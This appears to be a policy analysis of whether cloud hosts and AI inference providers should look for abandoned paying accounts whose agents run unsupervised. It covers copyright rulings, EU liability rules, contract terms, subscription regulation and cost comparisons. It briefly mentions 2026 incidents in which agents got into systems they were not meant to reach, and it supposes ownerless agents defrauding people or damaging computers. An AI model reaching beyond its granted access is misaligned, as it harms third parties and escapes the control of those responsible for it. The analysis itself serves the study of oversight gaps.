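| Paid, abandoned, with a complaint | Never logs in or answers, and a researcher complains after a year | Whether a complaint leads the host to discover the absence |

The experiment should last about three years, since some providers wait two years before they act on inactivity. At $10 a month each, the 120 paid accounts would cost $43,200, plus model calls. The researchers would record each time a provider asked for confirmation that someone was still there, paused an account or closed one. They could run a similar test with inference providers.

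If none of the 30 hosts looked into the abandoned accounts, probably fewer than 10% of similar hosts do. If a host paused its free account but left the paid one running, it evidently could detect inactivity and chose to ignore it in a paying customer.

This would show whether hosts look for abandoned accounts, but not how common those accounts are. To measure that, a host would have to randomly select paying customers who had not logged in for two years and ask them to confirm that they still wanted the service. If they didn't answer, the host would try to reach them by phone, by post and through any second contact, without suspending anyone. A similar group that received no message would show how many customers would have cancelled anyway. The results would replace several of the invented numbers in the worked example, including how many accounts are abandoned, how many live customers ignore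 messages and how much revenue a reminder costs.

A further trial could test why hosts seldom look for abandoned accounts. Researchers would compensate one group of hosts for the revenue they lost by closing abandoned accounts, and cover another group's costs from suspending live customers by mistake. A third group would receive nothing. If only the hosts covered for mistakes began to search, the fear of wrongful suspensions would be the main obstacle. If compensation for lost revenue was enough to make hosts search, the popular explanation that they don't want to lose the revenue would be right.

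## Court rulings, statutes and shutdown cases on the risk of acting

No one has run that trial, but two lawsuits against Cox Communications, an American internet provider, revealed emails in which staff explained why they kept customers who broke the rules. The lawsuits also help show how much legal risk a provider takes by keeping an abandoned customer, which it has to weigh against the risk of cutting off an active one.

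### Why Cox kept customers it could have cut off

Cox sells internet access and doesn't host its customers' files. Music companies paid specialist firms to find subscribers who were sharing pirated songs and report them to Cox. *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), the federal Fourth Circuit appeals court's ruling in the first of the two cases, describes how Cox responded. It ignored the first report about each subscriber and sent warning emails after the next six. Later reports led to suspensions, which the subscriber could end by clicking a button or calling a technician. Cox considered ending the subscription only after the thirteenth report, and it reset the count every six months. By comparison, it gave subscribers who used too much bandwidth only three strikes.

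In 2009 the manager of Cox's abuse team wrote to staff that they could reconnect customers they had cut off for piracy and "collect a few extra weeks of payments for their account". Cox stopped doing this in September 2012, but it then almost stopped cutting people off. Over the next two years it ended 21 subscriptions, at least 17 of them for late payment or heavy bandwidth use. When one customer ignored a final warning, a manager told an employee to suspend him "one LAST time", noting that he "pays us over $400/month" and that every customer they cut off "becomes lost revenue".

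In the second case, the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) quotes a similar email from an employee who expected a customer to break the rules again but wanted to give him another chance because he "pays 317.63 a month". In 2013 and 2014 Cox received 163,148 reports from the music companies' detection firm. It cut off 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use rules, which cover piracy among other things. Complete Music Update's *Majors tell US Supreme Court to ignore ISPs doom and gloom predictions* quotes the record companies' complaint that Cox cut off 619,711 subscribers for non-payment over the same period.

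These emails are better evidence of a revenue motive than anything in providers' published rules, because staff didn't expect outsiders to read them. However, Cox's opponents selected them. The Fourth Circuit had evidence of only four such customers from after September 2012, though it concluded that Cox made its decisions solely to avoid losing revenue from paying subscribers.

Cox's lawyers offered another motive. They told the Supreme Court that 48 of the 49 accounts most often accused of piracy belonged to organisations such as smaller internet providers, university housing and military barracks, according to Complete Music Update's *Billion dollar piracy win for majors defies common law and common sense*. Cutting off one of these accounts would have disconnected many innocent people. That is a good reason to keep those 48, but it hardly explains a note about one customer's monthly payment.

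The disconnections for non-payment don't prove that Cox was indifferent to live customers either. An unpaid bill is much easier to verify than an operator's absence, and the customer can fix the problem by paying. A host may therefore be willing to cut off non-payers but afraid to search for abandoned accounts.

Cox also didn't have to search for the customers in its cases, because somebody had already reported them, and it still often chose to keep them. A company that reasons this way is unlikely to spend money looking for absent customers nobody has complained about.

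### The Supreme Court's ruling for Cox

In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for its subscribers' infringement of 10,017 songs and other works and awarded the music companies $1 billion. The music companies sued under two legal theories, vicarious and contributory liability. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from someone else's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise that person. It is contributorily liable if it intentionally helps or encourages infringement.

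In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the first theory and upheld the second. It threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages. The Supreme Court then reversed what was left of the verdict on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability now requires intent, which a copyright owner can show in only two ways:

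- The provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get pirated music.
- The service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.

Both tests come from earlier rulings. In 1984 the Court protected the maker of a video recorder because the device had lawful uses, and in 2005 it held a file-sharing company liable for encouraging piracy. Cox had done nothing to promote piracy, and internet access has lawful uses. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe" is not enough, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports.

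Sony and the other music companies argued that Cox kept known infringers because it wanted their fees. Cox replied that a company can want its subscribers' money without wanting them to pirate music, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband So Important That Even Infringement Needn't Knock Pirates Offline, Cox Says*. The US government supported Cox. MediaPost's *Music Companies To SCOTUS* quotes the government's lawyer, who argued that the evidence showed at most that Cox "was indifferent to its subscribers' infringement". A host would probably be indifferent to an abandoned account too, and under this ruling indifference doesn't make a provider liable.

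The other two justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's reasoning. Sotomayor argued that earlier rulings had left room for other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting, and that the majority had closed them off without a proper explanation. She also pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet companies from copyright claims on conditions that include having a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. She warned that providers no longer at realistic risk of liability have little reason to meet those conditions. The majority answered that the act provides a defence and doesn't create liability.

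The ruling greatly changes providers' incentives. The music companies put the number of infringing subscribers at about 60,000, so the $1 billion award came to roughly $16,700 for each. Even the customer who paid $317.63 a month would have taken more than four years to bring in that much, so keeping known infringers would have been a bad bargain. After the ruling, a US provider that merely keeps them should normally expect to pay nothing for their infringement, however many reports it has received.

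### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling is about copyright. It would help a host if, for example, the dead developer's agent kept copying newspaper articles onto a website, but it doesn't decide who pays if the agent defrauds someone, leaks medical records or damages another company's computers.

The ruling applies broadly within copyright law. The Congressional Research Service expects it to make lawsuits harder to win against AI companies and online shops whose users infringe. The law firm Sterne Kessler thinks it strengthens the defence of companies whose AI systems have many lawful uses, but still advises providers to keep reasonable policies on repeat infringers. The ruling doesn't affect a provider's liability for its own infringement. This could matter more to an inference provider, whose model produces the text, than to a host that only rents out the machine.

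The form of billing might matter too. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged subscribers a flat monthly fee and would have earned just as much without the piracy. The judges contrasted this with a 1963 case in which a department store took a percentage of every record a trader sold on its premises, including illegal copies. A host with flat-rate billing looks more like Cox. An inference provider with metered billing earns more each time an infringing agent sends a request, which is a little closer to the department store. A court would also have to find that the provider could supervise the agent, and there is no obvious precedent for that. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the case, so other appeals courts may rule differently.

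Trademark law has been harder on hosts. Akanoc Solutions rented servers to websites that sold counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods and failed to stop them after the fashion company complained. In 2011 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held Akanoc and its manager liable for $10.8 million, including $10.5 million for trademark infringement. A company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Future defendants will probably ask courts to apply the reasoning in Cox to trademark cases, but for now a host that ignores complaints about counterfeits risks liability. Because Louis Vuitton had told Akanoc about the websites, the case encourages hosts to answer complaints but gives them little reason to search for problems no one has reported.

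### Could a victim sue a host for negligence?

Suppose the developer's agent gives a stranger bad financial advice and he loses his savings. To win a negligence suit against the host in the United States, he would have to show that the host owed him a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused his loss. Duty is the main obstacle, because American courts generally don't require one person to protect strangers from another unless those two people have a special relationship. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists relationships such as those between parents and their young children or jailers and their prisoners. The list doesn't include hosts and their customers, though it is open to additions.

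A stranger harmed by the agent could argue instead that the host was itself creating the danger by supplying a machine to an agent nobody controlled. He would then have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult if the host had never heard of the agent. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and most of the harm an agent on a rented server can do to a stranger is financial.

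Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) also protects hosts, by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would probably protect a host from liability for a defamatory web page that a customer's agent wrote. It is less clear whether it would protect the inference provider, which may count as having helped to create the text. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that failing to remove a terrorist group's supporters did not make social media companies liable for aiding the group's attack. The case was about an anti-terrorism law, but the Court relied on general principles of aiding and abetting.

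In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her son, who had used Character.AI's chatbot. Her claim that Google had aided the harm relied partly on the computing it supplied to Character.AI. But she also alleged that Google had helped develop the technology and knew of its dangers, which wouldn't be true of an ordinary host. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the claims were true.

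Negligence law therefore gives a host little reason to search for abandoned accounts, and may even give it a reason not to. A host that has marked an account as ownerless and left it running will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen trouble, so a host that doesn't want to close such accounts is safest if it never identifies them. This would change if courts treated periodic checks as part of ordinary care, but none appears to have done so.

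### The European rule on knowledge

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, a host is not liable for information it stores for a customer as long as it has no "actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content". To be protected from claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it keeps its protection only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it.

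Lefouili and Madio criticised this kind of rule for discouraging platforms from monitoring. Article 7 partly addresses that criticism, because a host doesn't lose its protection solely for looking for illegal content on its own initiative, provided it does so "in good faith and in a diligent manner". Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity.

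Article 7 protects a host for having searched but doesn't let it ignore what it finds. If a host checks its login records, finds that the developer hasn't logged in for two years, and writes to her three times without an answer, it knows that she may be dead but doesn't know of anything illegal. No law requires people to log in to their servers, and it isn't an offence to leave a program running. At this stage the search hasn't given the host actual knowledge under Article 6.

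An employee might then open the machine to see what the agent does. If it is running a fake bank page, the host has actual knowledge and must act, but nothing changes if it is sorting newsletters. The legal danger comes from examining the machine's contents, so the host can avoid it by pausing the machine without looking inside. It could also first contact the customer through another address or phone number.

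So the risk of gaining actual knowledge is a weak excuse for not searching for absent operators. It is a stronger excuse for a host that would examine the suspicious machines and then leave them running, because that host would be worse off than if it had never looked, despite Article 7.

A host that knows the operator is absent may have to respond differently when a victim later complains. Hosts commonly forward complaints to the customer and wait, as Stivala and colleagues found with security problems. If the host already knows that nobody will read the message, forwarding it can hardly count as acting quickly, so the host would have to deal with the content itself. This would add a small burden for the host and protect the victim better.

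The protection covers information that a host stores at a customer's request, which fits a web page better than an agent's spending or its attempts to break into other systems. Apparently, no court has decided whether an agent's files still count as stored at a customer's request after the customer dies. Even without the protection, a victim would need to show that the host was liable under national law.

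In 2018 the US Fourth Circuit held that a provider could be liable for its customers' copyright infringement if it knew of the infringement or was wilfully blind to it, meaning that it deliberately avoided confirming what it strongly suspected. Cox, the provider in that case, had deleted millions of reports from one detection firm without reading them. Since the 2026 ruling, knowledge alone no longer makes a provider liable. A provider that searches should therefore be no worse off for what it learns, but it also gains nothing by searching.

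### What contracts allow a provider to do

Standard terms leave customers little to sue for in breach of contract if a host closes a live account by mistake. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has long reserved the right to end its customer agreement for any reason with "at least 30 days' advance notice". It can suspend an account at once for narrower reasons, including security risks, possible fraud and unpaid bills. Its terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months, and they exclude lost profits.

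Google Cloud's standard terms also let it end the agreement on 30 days' notice and limit damages to about a year's fees. A separate inactivity clause lets Google end service to an unused project, but only if the project has incurred no fees while unused. Google's business contract therefore exempts paying customers, as many free plans do. Anthropic's commercial terms, which cover customers who buy model calls, similarly let either side end the agreement without giving a reason, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice.

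Each of these companies could already legally send an absent operator notice, wait 30 days and close the account. If the customer was alive but missed the emails, she could usually recover at most a year's fees. For a server that costs $10 a month, that is $120, or 6% of the $2,000 that a wrongful suspension costs the host in the worked example. So nearly all of the $2,000 must come from costs the law doesn't impose, such as goodwill refunds, staff time and lost customers.

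The cap protects providers less against large customers. A company that spends $500,000 a month could claim up to $6 million, and it has probably negotiated its own terms. Courts may also set the cap aside if a provider was grossly negligent or acted in bad faith. In Europe, consumers have extra protection against unfair contract terms, and the Digital Services Act generally requires a host to give the customer reasons when it restricts an account for illegal content or a breach of its rules.

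In January 2021, AWS suspended Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol, saying that Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued and argued, among other things, that it was entitled to 30 days' notice. A federal judge in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service, noting that the contract allowed AWS to suspend a customer immediately for a breach and that Parler had not denied being in breach.

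An absent operator who pays on time and follows the rules is not in breach, so a host would usually need to give full notice. This is a modest requirement because a host looking for abandoned accounts would have to wait for a reply anyway.

### Live customers who lost their accounts

The three best-known mistakes show other risks that a provider faces. All involved automated systems or checks of the kind that a search for absent customers would need, though none came from such a search.

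In May 2019 DigitalOcean, an American hosting company, locked the account of Raisup, a two-person French start-up. Raisup had briefly started about ten extra machines to process data, and an automated system wrongly flagged this as cryptocurrency mining. DigitalOcean restored the account after about 12 hours and then locked it again. More than a day later it told Nicolas Beauvais, one of the two, that the account would stay closed. He couldn't reach his backups, which were on the same account, and wrote on Twitter that DigitalOcean had killed his company. The post spread widely and DigitalOcean restored the account. It apologised and published an explanation of its errors, which said that the automated system also used a customer's payment history.

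The accidental deletion at Google Cloud in May 2024 affected far more people. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost the private cloud that ran many of its systems, and members couldn't see their accounts for about a week. Google explained that its staff had left one setting blank when they created the private cloud a year earlier. The system had filled in a one-year term and deleted everything when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning, because the system sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested. UniSuper recovered using backups, including some held by another company. The heads of both organisations issued a joint statement, and Google withdrew the tool its staff had used. Neither appears to have published what the failure cost.

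UniSuper was an active, paying customer when a timer that Google's engineers had not meant to set deleted its systems. A rule that closed accounts after two years without a login could fail in the same way if the warning didn't go out or if staff set the wrong date.

In July 2025 AWS closed the account of Abdelkader Boudih, a software developer who had been a customer for ten years. By his account, a consultant who had been paying his bills disappeared, and AWS asked Boudih to verify his identity. He sent documents, but AWS said it couldn't read them and then closed the account. Support staff gave him no clear answer about his data, and he concluded that AWS had deleted it. After he published the story in August, an AWS employee took up the case and the company restored his data.

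Here the payer had vanished while the operator was still there, the reverse of an abandoned paying customer. Boudih also answered the message, which the worked example assumes will protect a live customer. A host that asks thousands of people to prove they are still around will need staff to handle unreadable documents and other awkward replies. Otherwise, it will lose some of the customers who answered as well as those who didn't.

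### Reputation as the larger deterrent

Bad publicity seems to deter providers more than legal liability does, at least with ordinary accounts. A court could have awarded Raisup or Boudih little more than a year's fees under standard terms. In both cases the company reversed its decision after the customer's story attracted attention, apparently without a lawsuit. A provider that sells reliability has much more to lose from potential customers reading such a story than from the one customer involved.

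The risk of acting depends on who the customer is. A pension fund can get the head of Google Cloud to sign a public statement, and a developer who writes well can reach the front page of a technology forum. A small bakery owner whose website vanishes may just move to another host. Hosts seem to worry little about reputation or the law when the account is cheap and the customer obscure, judging by how readily some of the hosts that Canali and colleagues tested disrupted clean websites. Many abandoned accounts are probably of this kind.

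Publicised shutdowns are also a selected sample. Journalists and forum readers notice cases with large losses, sympathetic victims or absurd causes. They rarely hear about an account that a host closed by mistake and restored an hour later, and they don't hear from customers who gave up. Three cases in six years, at companies with enormous numbers of customers, can't show how often mistakes happen or how much harm a typical one does. A manager who has to approve a search for absent customers may still think of UniSuper first, and hardly anyone will notice if the search goes well.

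## Rules that made firms look for inactive or unknown customers

A manager who sees only risk in looking for inactive customers may still approve a search if a regulator insists. In 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, got Microsoft and Sony to look for people who were paying for online gaming memberships they no longer used. The companies agreed to stop charging those who did not start using their memberships again. This is the closest precedent for a duty to search for abandoned paying customers.

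### The search for players who had stopped playing

According to the CMA's *Online console video gaming* (2019), the investigation began in April 2019 and covered how Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo automatically renewed memberships. One of the CMA's concerns about Microsoft was that people might not have realised they were still paying for something they had stopped using. Microsoft and Sony each signed an undertaking, a formal promise that the CMA can ask a court to enforce. Neither admitted breaking the law.

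Microsoft's *Undertaking to the Competition and Markets Authority* covers Xbox Live Gold and Game Pass, and Sony's *Undertaking to the Competition and Markets Authority* covers PlayStation Plus. Both set out the same steps:

1. After 12 months without use, the company emails the member, explains how to stop the payments and warns that it will stop them itself if the member stays inactive for another 12 months.
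2. Six months later, it sends a second email.
3. After six more months, it turns off recurring billing.

The companies stop charging a member who doesn't reply, so the payments end even if she has died.

Microsoft had to repeat the search every day for at least three years. Sony had to do it once, count the members who were still inactive and paying at the end, and consider whether to do it again. Microsoft also agreed to keep a lapsed member's game achievements for a year, and Sony agreed to keep saved games for at least six months.

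The waiting periods favoured the companies. Someone who had already been inactive for five years when the search began would still pay for about another year, because the company had to send both emails first. At £10 a month, a member who stopped playing would pay about £240 before the charges ended, and neither undertaking requires a refund.

Microsoft also promised to turn off recurring billing for members it had permanently banned. A rule for hosts would need a similar clause. Without one, a host could pause an absent customer's machine and keep charging the fee while doing less work.

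Nintendo instead stopped selling its online service with automatic renewal as the default, the CMA announced when it closed the investigation in April 2022. Nintendo therefore does not need to search for inactive members, because their memberships end with the paid period if they do nothing. The same default at a hosting company would end service for nearly every absent operator. It would also shut down the servers of active customers who forgot to renew, and most businesses would presumably switch automatic renewal back on to avoid that.

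### How many people the search found

Both undertakings required the companies to report to the CMA how many members received each email and how many had their billing turned off. These figures are not on the CMA's case page, and nobody outside the CMA and the companies seems to know them. The nearest public number is Netflix's "few hundred thousand" inactive members, which comes from a voluntary decision.

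Some indirect evidence suggests that the search was not very costly. Microsoft said it would extend the change to the rest of the world after the UK, according to GamesRadar+'s *Changes to Xbox Game Pass and Xbox Live will be rolled out*. It probably would not have volunteered to do this if the process had been very expensive, although it may also have wanted to head off other regulators.

The three-year minimum ran out in early 2025. Microsoft's *Learn about recurring billing subscriptions in the United Kingdom*, a general help page, doesn't mention cancelling inactive memberships, but Microsoft could still be doing it. The precedent shows that a regulator can get large companies to promise to look for inactive customers, but not how well the search worked or whether it continued after the three years.

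### Why the same rule would misfire on servers

In the gaming case, the person who paid also lost out, so the CMA could rely on ordinary consumer law and didn't have to trace harm to strangers. An abandoned agent also wastes its owner's money, or her estate's, but the main concern is what it might do to other people, whom subscription law doesn't protect.

Use was easy to measure too. Sony counted members as inactive if they had not logged in, and hardly anyone keeps a gaming membership without intending to play. Microsoft's definition also refers to making no active use of the membership. A hosting company that applied that wording could argue that the dead developer's account is active, since her agent runs every hour. Sony's test would classify her as inactive as long as the agent doesn't log in to the control panel, but it would do the same to every customer who set up a server properly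 and left it alone.

That second group could be very large. If 30% of the live customers in the worked example hadn't logged in for a year (an invented figure, like the others), a host that applied Sony's test to its million accounts would flag about 300,000 live customers along with the 1,000 abandoned accounts. If 5% of those live customers missed the messages, the host would suspend about 15,000 of them. At $2,000 per mistaken suspension, the search would cost roughly $32,000 per abandoned account found, compared with $1,553 for the more selective screen in the original example.

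A mistaken cancellation was also easy to undo, because the player could rejoin and recover her achievements. Netflix similarly offered to keep cancelled members' profiles and preferences for 10 months, according to GameSpot's *Netflix Is Automatically Cancelling Inactive Subscriptions*. A host can keep a customer's files just as easily, but it can't recover the orders a shop missed while its website was down.

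This third difference is the easiest to reduce. The host could just pause machines and let a login restart them. If a mistake then cost $200, the search in the example would cost about $4,900 per abandoned account. Most hosts would still be unwilling to pay that much, and the search would be worthwhile for society only if each abandoned account did thousands of dollars of harm.

### Subscription laws mostly require reminders

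The UK has since passed a much broader law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its subscription rules start on 1 January 2027 (TLT, *DMCCA Subscriptions Regime*, 2026). The government brought the date forward from spring and refused to give businesses a grace period, although the CMA has said it will focus on helping them comply in the early months.

British consumers hold about 155 million subscriptions and spend about £26 billion a year on them, according to the UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026). Mondaq's *UK Subscription Contract Rules Now Start In January 2027* cites a government estimate that £1.6 billion of this, or about 6%, goes on subscriptions people no longer want.

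Traders will have to explain recurring charges before a customer signs up, make it simple to cancel, and allow a second 14-day cooling-off period after some renewals. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, they will also have to send customers a reminder every six months for monthly contracts, and two reminders towards the end of the term for annual contracts.

These reminders go to active and inactive customers alike, and the trader can keep charging someone who never answers. Einav and colleagues simulated a much stronger measure, in which a subscription would end unless the subscriber chose every six months to continue it. A reminder may well lead an inattentive customer to cancel, but if a customer has died, the reminders will keep going out twice a year for as long as her card works. In that respect the 2024 Act does less about absent customers than the gaming undertakings did.

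It also leaves out many of the accounts that matter here. The Department for Business and Trade's *Consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts regime* defines a subscription contract as one between a trader and a consumer, which Mondaq notes excludes business customers. Someone who rents a server for a hobby would probably count as a consumer. The developer in the running example would probably count as a business because she used her agent to answer clients, as would a company with a forgotten agent.

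Her contract might also be too old. In September, before the government published the detailed regulations, Mondaq expected existing contracts to come under the rules when they renewed. TLT, writing afterwards, says the rules apply to subscriptions that begin on or after 1 January 2027. If so, many accounts already abandoned will never generate a reminder.

JMW Solicitors' *DMCCA 2024* (2026) reports that the CMA will be able to fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, and predicts that sellers of online software will be among the most affected. A host with consumer customers will therefore have to build a system for sending reminders and handling cancellations. Adding a check for absent operators to that system would cost less than building one from scratch, but the law gives the host no reason to add it.

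The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024 that required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. Unlike the British law, it covered sales to businesses. The FTC had proposed yearly reminders for subscriptions to anything other than physical goods but dropped them from the final version. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to start, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The FTC began work on a replacement in early 2026 by asking for comments.

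An older American law still requires online sellers to disclose automatic renewals, get consent and offer a simple way to cancel. The FTC used it against Amazon, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over the way it signed people up for Prime, its delivery and streaming subscription. Some customers who had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period received refunds without applying. Amazon therefore had to search its records for paying customers who barely used the service, much as Microsoft and Sony did. But this was a one-off remedy for past conduct, and Amazon could measure use as easily as those two companies could.

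The European Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation covered problems such as misleading website design, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and free trials that turn into paid contracts. The act would be part of consumer law, so it probably wouldn't cover business accounts.

| Measure | Status | Business accounts | Search or reminder? |
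|---|---|---|---|
| UK gaming undertakings | Search duties began in 2022, and Microsoft's minimum period ended in 2025 | Excluded | Search, then an end to billing |
| UK subscription rules | Start on 1 January 2027 | Excluded | Reminder |
| FTC click-to-cancel rule | Struck down in July 2025, replacement at an early stage | Included | Neither |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal scheduled for late 2026 | Probably excluded | A reminder is more likely than a search |

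Only the gaming undertakings required a continuing search. Governments have mostly treated unwanted subscriptions as a problem of customers who could cancel if someone told them how. This approach makes sense when the customer is inattentive, but it does nothing about an agent that keeps running because its operator is dead. In an earlier impact assessment, the UK government described the money consumers would save as a transfer from firms and warned that the estimate was uncertain.

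### Identity checks for cloud customers

Another group of proposals would make cloud companies find out who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, similar to the identity checks that banks have long had to make. It would have required American companies that rent out computing, and foreign companies that resell it, to collect each customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

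The rule was meant to stop foreign hackers and governments from renting American machines anonymously. The department does not appear to have adopted it. The rule was based on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The other, which Trump had signed in 2021, was about malicious use of cloud computing and did not depend on the AI order. Even if adopted, the rule would probably not have covered an inference provider that sells only model calls, because it concerned services on which customers can run their own software.

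The agent incidents of summer 2026 don't appear to have led to rules requiring hosts or inference providers to look for absent customers. People were alarmed because agents had got into systems they weren't supposed to reach, so rules written in response are more likely to cover how developers test and contain their agents than to require providers to check whether a small customer is still alive.

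An identity check at sign-up would reveal little about whether a customer later abandoned the account. If the developer showed her host a valid passport in 2026 and died in 2028, the host's record in 2030 would still have her correct name and passport number and a card in her name, but nothing in it would show that she had died.

The host could repeat the check every year in a way that only a living person could pass, for example by asking for a new photograph. If this cost $1 per customer, the host in the worked example would spend $1 million a year to find at most 1,000 abandoned accounts, not counting the cost of dealing with customers who ignored the request. Many live customers would object, and some would send documents that the staff couldn't read, as happened to Abdelkader Boudih at AWS.

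A verified identity is more useful once the host suspects that a customer is absent, and it makes it easier for a victim to claim against the estate. A second contact, which is very easy to collect at sign-up, would often be more useful.

### Domain names that depend on an answered email

In 2013, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, changed its standard contract with registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Registrars must now check a customer's email address or telephone number after a new registration and after certain changes. If the customer doesn't respond within 15 days, the registrar must verify the details by hand or suspend the name. Registrars must also ask customers every year to review their contact details, and a bounced message can trigger a new check.

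In June 2014 a group representing registrars reported that its members had suspended more than 800,000 domain names under the new rule since January. The registrars disliked the rule, so they had an interest in showing how much damage it did. Many of the names may have been unused, and an owner could usually restore one by clicking a link. Still, the figure suggests that many live customers ignore important messages, especially ones that look like scams.

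Registrars usually apply the rule by emailing a link and accepting a click as proof, so the developer's agent might click it for her. The yearly message is only a reminder, so a registrar can mistake a dead customer for a live one indefinitely if the mailbox still accepts email.

### Naming the hosts with the most abuse

Governments could also threaten hosts' reputations by publishing how much abuse occurs on each one's servers. In 2020 the Dutch justice minister did this for child sexual abuse images, using measurements by Delft University of Technology. The researchers counted the reports each host received and checked whether the material was gone within 24 hours, the limit the Dutch industry had agreed to. A Dutch authority can now also fine hosts that leave such material online.

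A quasi-experiment in eight countries, which compared groups that were not randomly assigned, gives a better idea of what publicity alone can achieve. Researchers at the University of Texas measured spam from the networks of 1,718 organisations and published rankings for some of them. Those organisations' spam fell by about 16% compared with the rest, so most of it continued.

A 2022 study of domain name abuse for the European Commission recommended that independent researchers monitor abuse at hosting companies, and that the companies keep their abuse rates below preset thresholds. It suggested financial rewards for registrars with low rates, and said those that stayed above the limit could lose their accreditation. Hosts don't generally need accreditation, so a regulator would have to find another penalty for them.

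Rankings and thresholds give hosts a reason to deal with abuse that outsiders can count. A host could have 1,000 abandoned agents that draw no complaints and still have the best record in the country. It might even move staff away from inactive accounts to answer complaints faster, since only complaints would affect its score. Noroozian and colleagues' proposal to measure how long abuse lasts would be fairer to large hosts, but it also starts counting only when someone reports the abuse.

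A regulator would need figures that only the hosts can produce to rank them on abandonment, such as the share of paying customers who have confirmed in the past two years that they still want the service. Microsoft and Sony had to give the CMA roughly this kind of figure. If the CMA had published those figures, other companies could have compared their own with them.

### What each option would change for a host

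We can use the decision formula to compare these options with liability. In the worked example, a search costs the host about $1.4 million, or $1,553 per abandoned account found. The comparison assumes that each of those accounts would otherwise do $5,000 of harm, and that the host currently bears none of it.

A duty to search would add a penalty for doing nothing. If the regulator had a one in ten chance of catching a host that ignored the duty, the fine would have to exceed about $14 million before searching cost the host less than ignoring the duty. That is a large fine, but a regulator that could fine firms up to 10% of turnover, as the CMA can, could impose it on a big host. A host that charged a million customers $20 a month would have a turnover of $240 million a year, so its maximum fine would be $24 million.

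The harder problem is defining the search. If the law leaves the method to the host, the host can choose a screen that flags almost nobody. A simple legal test, such as a year without a login, may require the host to write to hundreds of thousands of contented customers. A better test would combine several signs, as Google's tool for unattended projects does, but would be harder for a regulator to check.

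Liability lets the host choose how to search and gives it a reason to choose a good method. In the example, the host would search once it expected to bear about 31% of the harm. However, victims would first have to trace the harm to the right company. A host worried about lawsuits might also drop unattended customers it could have kept. An agent that harms many people slightly would lead to few lawsuits, because hardly anyone sues over a misleading email.

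A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. One could protect a host that closed a live customer's account in good faith, but it would add little because standard contracts already limit the customer's claim to about $120 of the $2,000 that a wrongful suspension costs in the example. Removing that $120 would lower the search cost per account found from $1,553 to about $1,486, and a host that bears none of the harm still wouldn't search.

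The other kind of safe harbour would protect a host from the victim's claims if the host had searched properly but missed an abandoned agent. This could matter much more, but only where the host would otherwise be liable. Since the Cox ruling, American hosts have had little liability for their customers' copyright infringement, and they face few negligence claims.

A public ranking could make the search worth its cost if customers move to hosts with better scores. In the example, the search would pay for itself if it kept about 3,900 customers, 0.4% of the total, from leaving. But it's hard to see why people would leave a host because of other customers' abandoned accounts, unless those accounts sent so much spam that other networks blocked the host's email.

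| Option | What changes for the host | Cost to live customers | Would it reach a quiet agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to search | It risks a fine if it does nothing | Messages for many, suspension for those who miss them | Yes, if the test looks for human activity |
| Liability for harm | It bears more of the harm | The host may drop unattended customers as a precaution | Only if the host expects the agent to do harm later |
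| Safe harbour for good-faith closure | Mistakes cost it slightly less | They lose a claim that was small anyway | Not without another reason to search |
| Public ranking by abuse | It may lose business if it scores badly | Higher prices, or hasty suspensions after complaints | No |
| Renewal reminders | Some inattentive customers leave | Little, and some save money | No |

A duty to search is the only option in the table that gives a host a direct reason to look for an agent nobody has complained about. It is also the option most likely to disturb live customers, though a second contact could prevent much of that harm. If the second contact reached four-fifths of the live customers who had not answered the first, the host would wrongly suspend about 100 of them instead of 500, and the cost per abandoned account found would fall from $1,553 to about $665.

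Imposing even a well-designed duty is risky before anyone knows how many abandoned agents exist. A regulator could first make hosts report on a random sample. The host in the example might have to write to 1% of the customers who hadn't logged in for a year, about 3,000 people, without suspending anyone. If a tenth of those who replied cancelled, the host would lose about $100,000 in future margin. Around 160 customers wouldn't reply, and the host would have to telephone all of them or write to them by post to find the ten or so who were gone.

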